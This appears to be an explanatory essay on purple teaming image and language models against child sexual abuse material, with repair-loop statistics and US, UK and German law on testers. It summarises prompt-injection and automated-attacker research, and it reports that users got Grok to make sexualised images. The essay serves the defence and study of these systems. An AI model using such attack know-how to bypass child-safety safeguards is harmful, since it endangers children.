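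Most of that work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term purple teaming for the combination of automated attack and retraining. It found that a more successful attacker can lead to a worse repair, contrary to what developers tend to assume. The researchers ran two automated attackers against the same small model. One succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts during training and the other in 33.39%. They then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successes. Under the strongest of three unseen attacks, the copy that had learned from the more successful attacker failed 47.5% of the time, and the other copy failed 27.5% of the time.

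He and colleagues attribute part of the gap to repetition. Both attackers tended to find one strategy that worked and then reword it. Training a model on thousands of these rewordings may teach it to resist only that strategy, so a long list of failures can be a poor basis for fixing the model.

The lesson probably applies to other harms, but the numbers may not. With prompt injection, the user is innocent and the model has to ignore the planted instruction while still finishing the user's task. The model can simply refuse a request for CSAM, because the user is the attacker. Wallace and colleagues name self-harm, illicit advice, and biological, chemical and cyber risks as jailbreak topics, but not child sexual abuse.

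### The repair loop

Child safety organisations seem to use the term "purple teaming" rarely, if at all. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Technology Coalition, an industry alliance, recommends testing that changes as safeguards improve and leads to measurable improvements in safety. That is much of what a purple team does, but the guide calls all of it red teaming.

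A full loop begins with an attack on the version of the system that users will get. The company records how each safeguard responded to every attempt, so the blue team can trace each failure.

The two sides then diagnose the failure. If a harmful image reached the tester, every safeguard in its path let it through, so it helps to identify the one best placed to stop it. The request may have been so innocent that no request filter could have caught it, but the output filter examined the image and gave it too low a score. Or the output filter may have been sound but never received the image because of a programming error. Red teamers can help because they know what they changed between their last failed attempt and the one that worked.

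Next, the blue team makes a repair, such as retraining the model without some of the harmful data, adding harmless examples to the training data, or changing a filter. Ofcom also mentions a simpler measure, updating the service's list of prohibited prompts. This takes minutes but blocks very little beyond the listed prompts. Lowering a filter's threshold blocks far more but also causes more false refusals.

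The red team then attacks the repaired system with attempts that the blue team hasn't seen. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which describes its method as a "closed-loop purple team approach", shows why new attacks are needed. The researchers fine-tuned a language model called Granite on attacks that had worked. The model then recognised 397 of the 400 attacks in a test set, up from 146. But when they ran their attack program again on the fine-tuned model, it still succeeded between 33.7% and 75.9% of the time, down from 100%. The same fine-tuning helped a second model, Qwen, much more, and barely changed the attack success rate for a third, Llama.

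A repaired model also needs testing on harmless requests, because the repair can make it overcautious. After fine-tuning, Granite wrongly flagged 26 of the 400 non-attack items in the test set, up from 8. Repairs don't always make a model more cautious, however. Zhou and colleagues let their models reject their own replies, and the original model rejected 39.2% of them, compared with 11.25% for the trained defender. The defender was better at telling safe replies from unsafe ones, so it could be both safer and less cautious.

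Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, release it to fewer people, repeat the cycle or withhold it. It helps to set the acceptable rates before the results come in, because a team under pressure to launch can find reasons to accept almost any number afterwards. Feffer and colleagues suggest settling three questions about any repair: who is in charge of it, how to evaluate whether it works, and who is accountable if it doesn't.

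### A worked example

In this invented example, an image service prepares 4,000 proxy attacks, which ask for lawful material that stands in for images that nobody may legally produce. It randomly splits the attacks into two sets of 2,000 and hides one from the blue team. The red team runs the other set, and 40 attacks (2%) succeed.

The records show that in 30 of the 40 cases the output filter scored the image just below its threshold. The other 10 images came from a new editing feature that wasn't connected to the filter. The blue team lowers the threshold and connects the editing feature. When the red team runs the sealed set against the repaired service, 6 attacks (0.3%) succeed.

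The company also submits 5,000 harmless requests before and after the repair. False refusals rise from 20 to 80.

| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy attacks that succeeded | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5% to 2.7% | 0.14% to 0.65% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 of 5,000 (0.4%) | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.26% to 0.62% | 1.3% to 2.0% |

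A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. These come from Wilson's formula, which copes better with rare events than the simplest textbook method does:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The two intervals for attacks are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Successful attacks fell by 85%, from 40 to six, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The true rate after the repair could also be more than double the 0.3% that the company is likely to quote. The rise in false refusals is too large to be due to chance.

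The two attack rates are comparable because the attacks were split at random. If the red team had written the second set from scratch, it might have written easier attacks, perhaps because it was tired or short of time, and the rate would have fallen even if the repair had no effect.

#### Why the first 2,000 attacks can't measure the repair

The company needed a second set of attacks because the blue team had studied the open set and could have stopped all 40 successes without improving anything else. If the team blocked only the exact wording of those 40 requests, and the service always gave the same output for the same request, a second run of the open set would produce no successes in 2,000 attempts. By the rule of three, the failure rate would appear to be below 0.15%, while attacks with any other wording would still succeed about 2% of the time.

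Real image generators can give a different image each time for the same request, which can also mislead a team that reruns only the attacks that worked. If every attack had a 2% chance of succeeding on each try, rerunning the 40 successful ones would produce about one success even if nobody had repaired anything. The team would conclude that it had fixed 39 of the 40 failures.

The old attacks are still worth keeping because retesting them can show that one of the blue team's fixes has stopped working after an update. But it doesn't show how often attacks the blue team hasn't seen would succeed.

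The sealed set also needs replacing before the next round once the blue team has examined the 6 remaining failures, because the team then knows what is in it. A new set is likewise needed if a team tries five different repairs on one sealed set and keeps the repair with the lowest score, since that score will be partly due to luck.

Even a fresh sealed set contains the same kinds of attack as the open one, because the same people wrote both at the same time. An offender would adapt to the repaired service, so the red team should also spend some time attacking it freely and report those results separately from the 0.3%.

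#### Is the repair worth the refusals?

The answer depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks like those in the test, and suppose the 5,000 harmless requests are typical of the rest. The repair would reduce successful attacks from about 20 to 3, but it would increase false refusals from about 4,000 to 16,000, or roughly 700 extra refusals for each harmful image prevented. If attacks were ten times as common, there would be about 70 extra refusals for each image prevented.

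Many people would accept either drawback to prevent an image of child abuse, but the company may be able to avoid it. Lowering the threshold probably caused far more of the new refusals than connecting the editing feature to the filter did, and the company could test the two changes separately to find out. It could also repeat the process and train a more accurate filter. If the 5,000 requests were chosen to be difficult, such as requests for pictures of swimming lessons, the refusal rate for ordinary traffic would be much lower than 1.6%.

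### Red, blue and purple compared

The table describes typical cases. A company can vary most of the entries, particularly independence, by choosing who takes part.

| | Red teaming | Blue teaming | Purple teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Find ways to make the system fail | Build, run and repair safeguards | Repair failures and check each repair |
| **Knowledge shared** | Often none until the final report | The blue team knows its own safeguards, but may not know about a test | Both sides share findings as they go |
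| **Independence** | High for outside testers with no stake in the result, lower for employees | Low, because defenders assess their own work | Falls as testers help to design repairs |
| **Product** | A record of failures and an attack success rate | Working safeguards and records of what they blocked | Repaired safeguards, with attack and refusal rates before and after |
| **Stopping point** | The time or money runs out, or the testers reach their goal | None while the service is running | The system meets limits set in advance, or the company withholds it |
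| **What an outsider may conclude** | These failures were possible in the version tested | Safeguards exist, but they may not work well | The company repaired known failures, and unseen attacks show how far the repair extends |

A clean red-team result and a successful purple-team exercise support different conclusions, though they can look alike in a company's announcement because both end with few attacks getting through. The red team attacked a system it had no part in building, while the purple team kept changing the system until its own attacks stopped working.

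### Hard cases

Many red teams suggest fixes. Thorn (2025), for example, sells AI companies a "child safety red teaming" service that includes recommendations for reducing the risks it finds. This is still red teaming, because the recommendations are part of a report and the client may ignore them. It becomes purple teaming when the client makes a repair and Thorn attacks the repaired model. Ofcom makes the distinction less clear by suggesting that a red team can fix the vulnerabilities it finds, although the same paper states that red teaming is not a mitigation. A red team that installs a filter is doing the blue team's job during that work.

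A charity that advises a company on its filters but never attacks the model is doing neither red nor purple teaming. Its experts might point out that a filter treats all pictures of children at the beach as suspicious, or that moderators don't recognise a common pattern of grooming. This is close to NIST's sense of a blue team as independent reviewers who recommend fixes, though under this section's definition the charity would advise the blue team rather than belong to it. The distinction matters if the company later asks the same charity to test the filters. The European Commission would see a problem with that, because its rules for banks bar the specialists who design the attack scenarios from doing blue-team work for the same bank at the same time.

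The work of in-house experts is similarly hard to classify. OpenAI says it has child-safety specialists on staff who help to refine its safeguards continuously. That describes blue-team work. It would also be purple teaming if someone attacked each refinement, but we can't tell from the job title whether anyone does.

An automated loop with no people in it is a real but partial form of purple teaming. It fits the definition because the attacker tries again after each repair. But every repair is a change to the model's weights, so the loop can't reveal that an editing feature bypasses the output filter. People also still decide what counts as harmful and whether to release the model, when they write the scoring rules and read the results. If nobody attacks the finished model with anything from outside the loop, the loop is better described as a training method than as a test.

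*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains an attacker model against a second model, points out that the attacker can be reused after training and recommends keeping it in controlled settings for authorised testing. An attacker trained to defeat child-protection safeguards would need particularly tight control, because an offender could use it for the same purpose.

### Is purple teaming just red teaming done properly?

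Some security professionals think that the term "purple teaming" describes nothing new. Miessler (2016), in *Purple Team Pentests Mean You're Failing at Red and Blue*, puts the case most bluntly, calling a red team that keeps its findings to itself "a band of marauders". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A red team exists to improve the organisation that it attacks.
2. Its findings can improve the organisation only if the defenders learn about them.
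3. A red team that doesn't share its findings is therefore failing at its job.
4. Purple teaming adds nothing to red teaming except this sharing.
5. So purple teaming is just red teaming done properly.

Official definitions of red teaming already include some of the cooperation with defenders that characterizes purple teaming. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* says the red team's objective is to improve security, partly by demonstrating what works for the defenders. Feffer and colleagues note that the 2023 US executive order described AI red teaming as often done "in collaboration with developers".

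The weak step in the argument is the claim that purple teaming adds only sharing, because it also adds another attack on the repaired system and a check on harmless requests. Without these, a red team can share and explain every finding, and the blue team may still make a narrow repair that stops only the reported attacks. Nobody will notice until an offender tries something else. The experiment with two automated attackers also counts against the argument. The attacker that succeeded twice as often led to the weaker model, but it should have led to the stronger one if good red teaming and full sharing guaranteed a good repair.

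The European rules for banks give another reason to distinguish the terms. They put a secret attack before the collaborative exercise because a bank that shared everything from the first day couldn't test how it copes with an attack it doesn't expect. The collaborative exercise then lets the bank learn from an attack it knows about.

Miessler makes a stronger case against purple teams as permanent departments. In a separate essay he calls purple a function, and compares a purple team to a marriage counsellor, whom a couple may need for a while but shouldn't depend on in order to talk. He also thinks that much of the demand for purple-team services comes from marketing. Dale (2019), in *Red, Blue and Purple Teams*, defends a collaborative purple model, arguing that the traditional hostility between attackers and defenders is out of date. Miessler wants the same cooperation, and the two differ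 mainly over whether it needs a name. A name is useful for generative models, because a reader who is told only "we red teamed the model" can't know whether anyone tested the repairs.

### Can testers judge a defence they helped to build?

The opposite worry is that purple teaming changes too much. Testers who help to build a safeguard may stop being good judges of it. Step by step, the argument is:

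1. To judge a safeguard fairly, testers must be willing and able to show that it fails.
2. People who helped to build a safeguard want it to work, and tend to see it as its other builders do.
3. In purple teaming, the testers help to build the safeguard.
4. So a purple team's finding that the safeguard works is not independent evidence.

Interviews by Ren and colleagues provide some evidence for the claim about builders. Testers who worked alongside developers tended to attack models in the ways the developers expected. Financial regulators have made rules about this risk. A bank may use its own staff as testers, but the European Commission notes that the bank must hire external testers every three tests, and that a mixed team counts as internal.

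One reply is that testers can share their findings without designing the repair. A tester who explains how an attack worked has little reason to defend the filter someone else builds in response, but would have more reason if they had proposed it themselves. Companies could reduce the problem by leaving the design to the blue team, though they would lose some useful advice.

Another reply is that inside knowledge makes an attacker more dangerous. He et al. test defences against attackers who know how they work, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once the secret is out. A purple-team tester already has that knowledge, while an outsider would have to acquire it. On this view, a purple team that tries hard and fails provides better evidence that the defence works than an outsider who fails. But a reader of the final report can't check how hard the team tried.

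The worry also applies more to good results than to bad ones. A purple team has no motive to invent a failure in its own safeguard, and other people can repeat the attack. Only a report that the safeguard works needs independent support, so an outsider can mostly trust a purple team's list of remaining failures while treating its success rate with caution.

Automated attackers can share the defender's blind spots. Zhou and colleagues built both sides from one model, and some later systems use a single model for both roles. If the shared model has never learned a term that offenders use, the attacker can't use it and the defender won't learn to recognise it. Training the judge in the same loop, as *TriPlay-RL* does, could let all three drift together. *TriPlay-RL* guards against this by training the judge on labels that several experts settle by majority vote.

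Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-Red both to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 and to measure how well the training had worked. They partly addressed this overlap between training and testing by holding some material back. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also reserved whole categories of task for testing and reran attacks that people had written for a contest in 2025.

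The results varied widely with the test. None of the human attacks worked. When GPT-Red made new attacks on the model in scenarios like those of the contest, fewer than 4% succeeded. On the hardest reserved material, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. Publishing only the result for human attacks would have been accurate but misleading. Wallace and colleagues published all three, and they acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not.

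The argument about independence is therefore a reason not to use purple teaming to certify that a system is safe, but it doesn't count against purple teaming while a company is still making repairs. The natural arrangement is to let attackers and defenders cooperate until the system meets its limits, and then to bring in testers who took no part in the repairs and won't have to fix what they find. Security exercises often add a referee. NIST's *White Team* describes a group that enforces the rules, scores both sides and resolves disputes. A similar group could hold the sealed attacks and grade the outputs without knowing which version of the model produced them.

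For most harms, the main obstacle to this arrangement is cost. Testing for child sexual abuse also faces a legal obstacle, because a company can't invite a new team of outsiders to attack the model unless the law allows it.

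## What the law lets a tester do

In ordinary security testing, the system owner's permission makes the attack legal. For example, testers commit no crime by breaking into a bank's network if the bank hired them to do it. An AI company can likewise let testers attack its model, but it cannot give them permission to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A tester who gets the model to produce such an image may have committed the same crime as an offender who typed the same prompt.

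American federal law has no exemption for testers. In 2026 Britain gave ministers the power to create one, although they don't appear to have used it yet.

### When the output is the crime

In the United States, the federal child pornography statutes cover images that use a real minor, computer-generated images that viewers could not distinguish from a real minor, and images altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code separately covers obscene depictions of minors, including drawings, even if the child doesn't exist. Producing such a depiction carries five to 20 years in prison.

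Using an image model to turn an ordinary photograph of a real child into a sexual one comes under the child pornography statutes, even if the person is a tester. If the model invents the child, prosecutors are more likely to use section 1466A. Neither set of statutes has an exception for testing a safeguard. A person who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police has a defence, but only against a charge of possession. It therefore helps someone who comes across an image by accident more than someone who set out to make one.

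The split between the two sets of statutes goes back to *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors. The Court had earlier allowed bans on real CSAM because making it harms a child, and it reasoned that a purely virtual image has no such victim. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which relies on the rule that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity.

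A jury decides whether an image is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, quoted in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), a work is obscene if it appeals to "the prurient interest" by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A tester might argue that an image made for research has scientific value, but the test applies to the work itself, and few companies would want to be the first to make that argument in court.

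Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not the rest, which includes faked pornographic images of teenage girls. A tester can't know before running a prompt which kind the model will produce.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

Prosecutors accuse Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, of using an image generator on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children, and of sending some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and also with transferring obscene material to a child under 16.

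The trial court dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that people may possess obscene material in their homes. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban the possession of CSAM even at home, but that case concerned real children. The government appealed, and in August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal. The judges had "some concerns" about where the older cases draw the line, given how realistic generated images have become, but said that only the Supreme Court could move it.

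The panel was unanimous, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reports that one judge wrote separately to say courts would benefit from more Supreme Court guidance. Calvert (2026) also asks for that guidance in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

The court also left open whether an apparently virtual image might be connected to real abuse through the generator's training data. Researchers have found real CSAM in datasets used to train image generators. The government hadn't developed this point enough for the judges to resolve it, according to The Daily Wire's *You Can't Be Charged For Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules*. Better evidence about the training data could change the outcome in a later case.

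The ruling does not make testing legally safer for developers, though headlines about the case could give that impression. It protects possession only in a home, which excludes a company's office. The production charge stands, and a red team tries to get the model to produce prohibited images. The government also conceded that Anderegg's images depicted no actual child, which a developer can't safely assume about its own model's output. The decision binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

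### The duty to report

Since the REPORT Act of 2024, online providers must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC and keep what they report for a year, according to Mithani (2025) in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The law protects providers from liability for reporting and storing the material as required, but it doesn't protect anyone from liability for making it. If a red team gets a model to generate CSAM, the company could therefore have to report material its own employee made.

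Outside testers are in a worse position. Account monitoring would show a user repeatedly trying to produce CSAM, and the log would not distinguish a researcher from an offender. The company would probably close the account and report the user. Pfefferkorn expects platforms to report all AI-generated CSAM, including the material that the First Amendment protects. That is understandable, since a moderator cannot settle a constitutional question from a single image. The case against Anderegg began with a report to NCMEC from Meta, Instagram's owner.

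An outside tester may also be breaking the company's terms of service, and the company could sue for that even if prosecutors bring no charges.

### Who may handle the material

Kale and colleagues summarise the position of four groups, mainly from an American point of view:

| Group | May see or hold CSAM | May use its hashes | May train a model on it | May generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | No | No | No | No |
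| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police and other law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Exceptions for developers are narrow. A company may be allowed, in certain cases, to convert CSAM it has detected on its own platform into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an image's content) and train a detection tool on them. It would have to work with a hotline or the police to access the material directly.

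The last column matters most for red teaming because a successful attack generates abuse material. A hotline may hold millions of abuse images but can't check whether a new model makes them. Only law enforcement can do that, and Kale and colleagues note that it may lack the money or technical expertise. So most people who know how to attack a model aren't legally allowed to generate the material.

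Testers can work through a permitted partner, but this is slow. Thorn builds CSAM classifiers without holding the images. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that when a classifier performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material. That delay would be a serious problem for purple teaming, because the defenders may make several repairs in a week.

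### Evidence that the law deters testing

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 Stanford study by Shelby Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu. They conducted 52 interviews, including with educators, platform staff, law enforcement, legislators and victims, and reviewed documents from four American school districts. Much of the study concerned schools and the "nudify" apps that pupils use on one another, but the researchers also found that legal risk was hampering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI model developers. Kale and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some developers avoid such testing entirely, while others test lawful stand-ins.

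Interviews like these can show that the fear exists and how people in the industry reason about it, but not how many companies hold back or how many more failures the missing tests would have found. Platform staff also have some reason to blame the law for work their employers haven't done.

That suspicion applies less to Thorn, a child-protection charity that sells red teaming. Rust-Smith said his colleagues would do more of it if there weren't "so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky. If the charity's expert staff can't tell what the law allows, a cautious company lawyer probably can't either.

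Some testing continues despite the legal limits. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but gave no details. Companies including Meta and Microsoft committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include this kind of red teaming. They have therefore promised to test for material that they cannot lawfully produce, and few discuss publicly how they do it.

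### The case for a federal safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from liability if they act within stated conditions. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass one for red teaming models against CSAM, with a tight scope. The case for it rests on four claims:

1. A developer can't know whether its safeguards stop CSAM unless someone attacks them.
2. The present law deters developers from making that attack.
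3. Lawful substitutes leave some failures undiscovered.
4. Congress could write an exemption narrow enough that offenders couldn't hide behind it.

#### Is an attack necessary?

Developers could filter the training data instead of attacking the model, but filtering is rarely complete. The aim is to build a model that can't make CSAM, by removing either children or nude adults from the data to prevent concept fusion. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose makers had automatically filtered out about 94% of the images of children. The model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses, a harmless combination the researchers used as a test.

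A developer that has cleaned its data therefore still has to check whether the cleaning worked. The first claim seems sound, but it shows only that someone must attack the model somehow, and Redmiles and her colleagues did so without producing any illegal material.

#### Is the law what stops developers?

A company has to plan around what the statute permits, even if prosecutors have little obvious reason to charge an engineer who was trying to protect children. Its individual employees are the ones who risk prison. Pfefferkorn describes red teamers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs", against offenders who accept no such limit.

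A better objection is that the law may not be the main obstacle at every company. After users got xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, Pfefferkorn argued in the *New York Times* that Congress should hold hearings and create a safe harbour. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports her proposal but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model. Pfefferkorn also wrote that firms like xAI "could be doing more", according to Newser's summary of her piece. A safe harbour would remove a reason, or an excuse, not to test, but it wouldn't make an unwilling company test its models.

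#### Do the substitutes leave a gap?

Nobody knows how well proxy tests on lawful material predict the real failure rate. Finding out would require running the proxy test and the real test on the same model and comparing the results, but the law forbids the real test. Kale and colleagues say it is not yet clear how anyone could exhaustively test a model's capabilities as long as it is illegal for researchers to generate CSAM.

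The third claim is therefore very plausible, but its supporters can't say how large the gap is. This may support a smaller exemption than Pfefferkorn proposes. If a few authorised teams ran both kinds of test on a range of models, everyone else could learn which proxies to trust, and most developers might never need to make an illegal image.

The gap must also be weighed against the harm of making the images. In the worked example, 40 attacks on the image service succeeded before the repair and 6 after it. Had those been real attempts at CSAM, one round of purple teaming would have produced 46 abuse images. Some might resemble real children whose ordinary photographs or abuse images were in the training data. The images could also leak, and someone would have to look at them. Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of this work.

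Part of Pfefferkorn's general case for testing answers this objection. Tens of millions of people use the major companies' models every day, so a weakness that testers miss stays open to a very large number of users. A tester's images can be kept on one locked machine and then deleted, while an offender's may circulate for years. This reply seems strong for a widely used service but weaker for a small model with few users.

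The law could also limit the harm directly, through a safe harbour that caps the number of images a tester may generate. A team can stop at the first success if it only wants to know whether a working attack exists, and it needs dozens of images only to measure the failure rate precisely. Most developers would presumably want to repair a model that produced CSAM even once, so they would lose little if they had to use proxies for the precise measurement.

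#### Can the exemption stay narrow?

Critics fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to make CSAM with impunity. The accusation against Anderegg supports this fear somewhat. According to his résumé, he was a software engineer with a background in AI models, which is close to what a company would look for in a tester.

Pfefferkorn proposes giving immunity only to people whom a particular company employs or has under contract. That would exclude someone working alone who claims after his arrest that he was doing research. It wouldn't necessarily exclude an offender who sets up his own company, so Congress would probably need some form of registration as well. The proposal would also exclude independent academics. A purple team's own finding that its fixes worked is weak evidence, and outsiders could check it only if the company invited them.

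The other political objection is that a safe harbour would help big technology companies. Pfefferkorn says she has met this view on Capitol Hill, where people feel that "Big Tech ought to be punished, not helped". She replies that this seems inconsistent with the push to free AI companies from regulation, and that nobody has a business case for generating CSAM. She points to the REPORT Act as a model, a short bill on a related subject that passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote.

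Her reply works best if the exemption covers only the test. A company that found a serious failure and released the model anyway should get no protection for the release. In return for the safe harbour, Congress could require the company to keep a record of each failure and what it did next. Large companies would still benefit most, since they have the staff and lawyers to meet the conditions, but they also run many of the most widely used models.

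### Weaker forms of protection

Even without action by Congress, the Department of Justice could publish what Pfefferkorn calls a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. The department set a precedent in 2022, when it adopted a policy against charging "good-faith security research" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Before that, researchers had reason to keep quiet about security flaws they found, because reporting them could expose the researchers to prosecution. According to Newser, Pfefferkorn thinks the change came only after major hacks by Russian adversaries, and that the same delay is now happening with AI.

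The precedent fits red teaming imperfectly. A hacking charge usually depends on whether someone had permission to enter a system. A good-faith researcher produces little except knowledge of a flaw, but a red team that succeeds produces an image that is illegal to possess. A charging policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and a later administration can withdraw it.

An executive order has the same weakness. Mithani points out that President Trump revoked President Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. One of those orders had led to a government report on reducing AI-generated CSAM, which called for more research on red teaming and noted the legal barriers. Companies could instead negotiate private agreements with the Department of Justice, but Pfefferkorn argues that this wouldn't scale and would favour the companies with the best lawyers.

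Some states have acted to protect testers. Arkansas, for example, added an exception for adversarial testing to its law on possessing CSAM. The exception applies only to state charges, so a developer in Arkansas who relied on it could still be prosecuted for the same image under the stricter federal statutes.

Federal law gave testers no protection when Mithani wrote in September 2025, and Pfefferkorn was still asking Congress for it after the Grok scandal. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would encourage developers to screen their training data for CSAM, which is a separate task from attacking the finished model.

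### The British testing defence

British law starts from a stricter position, because it has no equivalent of *Ashcroft*. Making, possessing or distributing an indecent image of a child is illegal even if a computer generated it. The Home Office has accepted most of the argument that Pfefferkorn makes in the United States. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test a model's ability to make such material, and that developers therefore can't tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

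The government's first proposal covered only investigations of tools built to make CSAM. In November 2025, the government widened the clause to cover ordinary AI models and two other kinds of material, extreme pornography and NCII (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The result is sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

#### How it works

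The Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to people the Secretary of State has authorised, but it provides no defence by itself. A tester therefore needs the regulations to be in place, and a personal or corporate authorisation, before starting.

An authorised person may carry out "technology testing activities". These cover testing whether someone could use a technology to create prohibited material, and investigating whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. The first suits a developer red teaming its own image generator, and the second an investigator examining a model seized from an offender.

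The definition also includes activities "in connection with" testing, which probably lets a red team keep its successful outputs for a while and attack the model again after a repair. It's less clear whether the blue team could use those outputs to train a better filter. That is a natural next step in purple teaming, but it is building a safeguard rather than testing. The regulations would need to settle this.

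The Act lists the offences to which a defence may apply, and the list differs across the United Kingdom:

| Material | England and Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecent images of children | Making, sharing, possessing | Making, sharing, possessing | Making, sharing, possessing |
| Tools built to make CSAM | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Extreme pornography | Covered | Covered | Covered |
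| Intimate images of adults | Creating, requesting, sharing | Sharing | No specific offence listed |
| Written guides to abusing children or making CSAM | Possessing | Possessing | Possessing |

The list oddly omits the same Act's offences of possessing realistic pornography that shows sex between relatives, or in which a performer pretends to be under 16. A tester checking a model for extreme pornography might well produce such material. Ministers can add offences to the list by further regulations.

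#### Conditions, penalties and Parliament

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let the Secretary of State vary, suspend or withdraw it, and set fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. They may also create new offences for testers who break the conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty. The Home Office says it wanted some criminal sanction available because the material is sensitive. A tester who went well outside an authorisation would presumably also lose the defence and face the ordinary offence, with a possible prison sentence.

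Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, but they don't vote on who receives an authorisation. The Home Office calls that decision "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and says it needs to be able to act promptly when testers change. Nearly everything that makes the defence safe or unsafe therefore depends on ministers, such as who qualifies, how testers store the images and how many people see them.

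During the Lords debate in November 2025, the minister promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Act doesn't guarantee these, because it only permits regulations to include conditions and doesn't specify any.

When the government announced the plan, it named AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the IWF as likely testers. The government can also authorise its own officials. If it authorised the IWF, a hotline could generate the material to test a model, which no hotline in the table from Kale and colleagues can do.

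#### Where the scheme stands

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under these sections by early December, and nobody can hold a valid authorisation without them. For now, a British developer that makes CSAM in a test is in the same legal position as before the Act.

The Act is also due to make it an offence to adapt, possess or supply a model optimised for making CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that this won't criminalise AI developers, and that it expects to use the testing defence to let relevant organisations possess such models for study. A red team that fine-tunes an open model to see what an offender could do with it would come close to committing this offence, so the regulations will be particularly important to it.

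Once the scheme starts, the number of developers who apply for authorisation will provide some evidence about the American debate. Many applications would suggest that the law was holding developers back, while very few would support their critics.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The Act does not require developers to test their models. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the plan in 2025 but called for a mandatory duty on developers to use the new provision. A voluntary scheme attracts companies that already care about the problem, but the worst models tend to come from other companies.

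In the wider debate about advanced AI, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls in December 2026 for a law requiring independent tests of the most capable models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it regulated alone, since American and Chinese companies develop most of it.

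Reynolds was speaking about frontier models in general, and his argument is weaker for CSAM. Several of the large American companies have already promised to red team for it, so a legal duty to do so would give them little reason to withdraw a product from the British market. His argument is stronger for open models from small developers abroad, who may never have heard of the duty and against whom a British regulator could hardly enforce it.

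Parliament can't sensibly require companies to run tests that would make their staff criminals, so a duty to test for actual CSAM has to wait for the regulations, although a duty to run proxy tests would not.

### Germany, the EU and Australia

The AI Act's rules on adversarial testing apply across the EU, but each member state sets its own criminal law on CSAM, within limits set by an EU directive. EU law can therefore require a developer to test its model adversarially even though national law prohibits the CSAM that testing might produce.

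Germany is the best-studied case. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), two public prosecutors, two legal scholars and two computer scientists worked through invented scenarios in which a user makes CSAM with someone else's model. They varied details such as the model's purpose and content moderation, and assessed who would be liable in each scenario. The user is generally the main offender, but the person responsible for the model may be liable for assisting. That person might be an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the company can't be the defendant.

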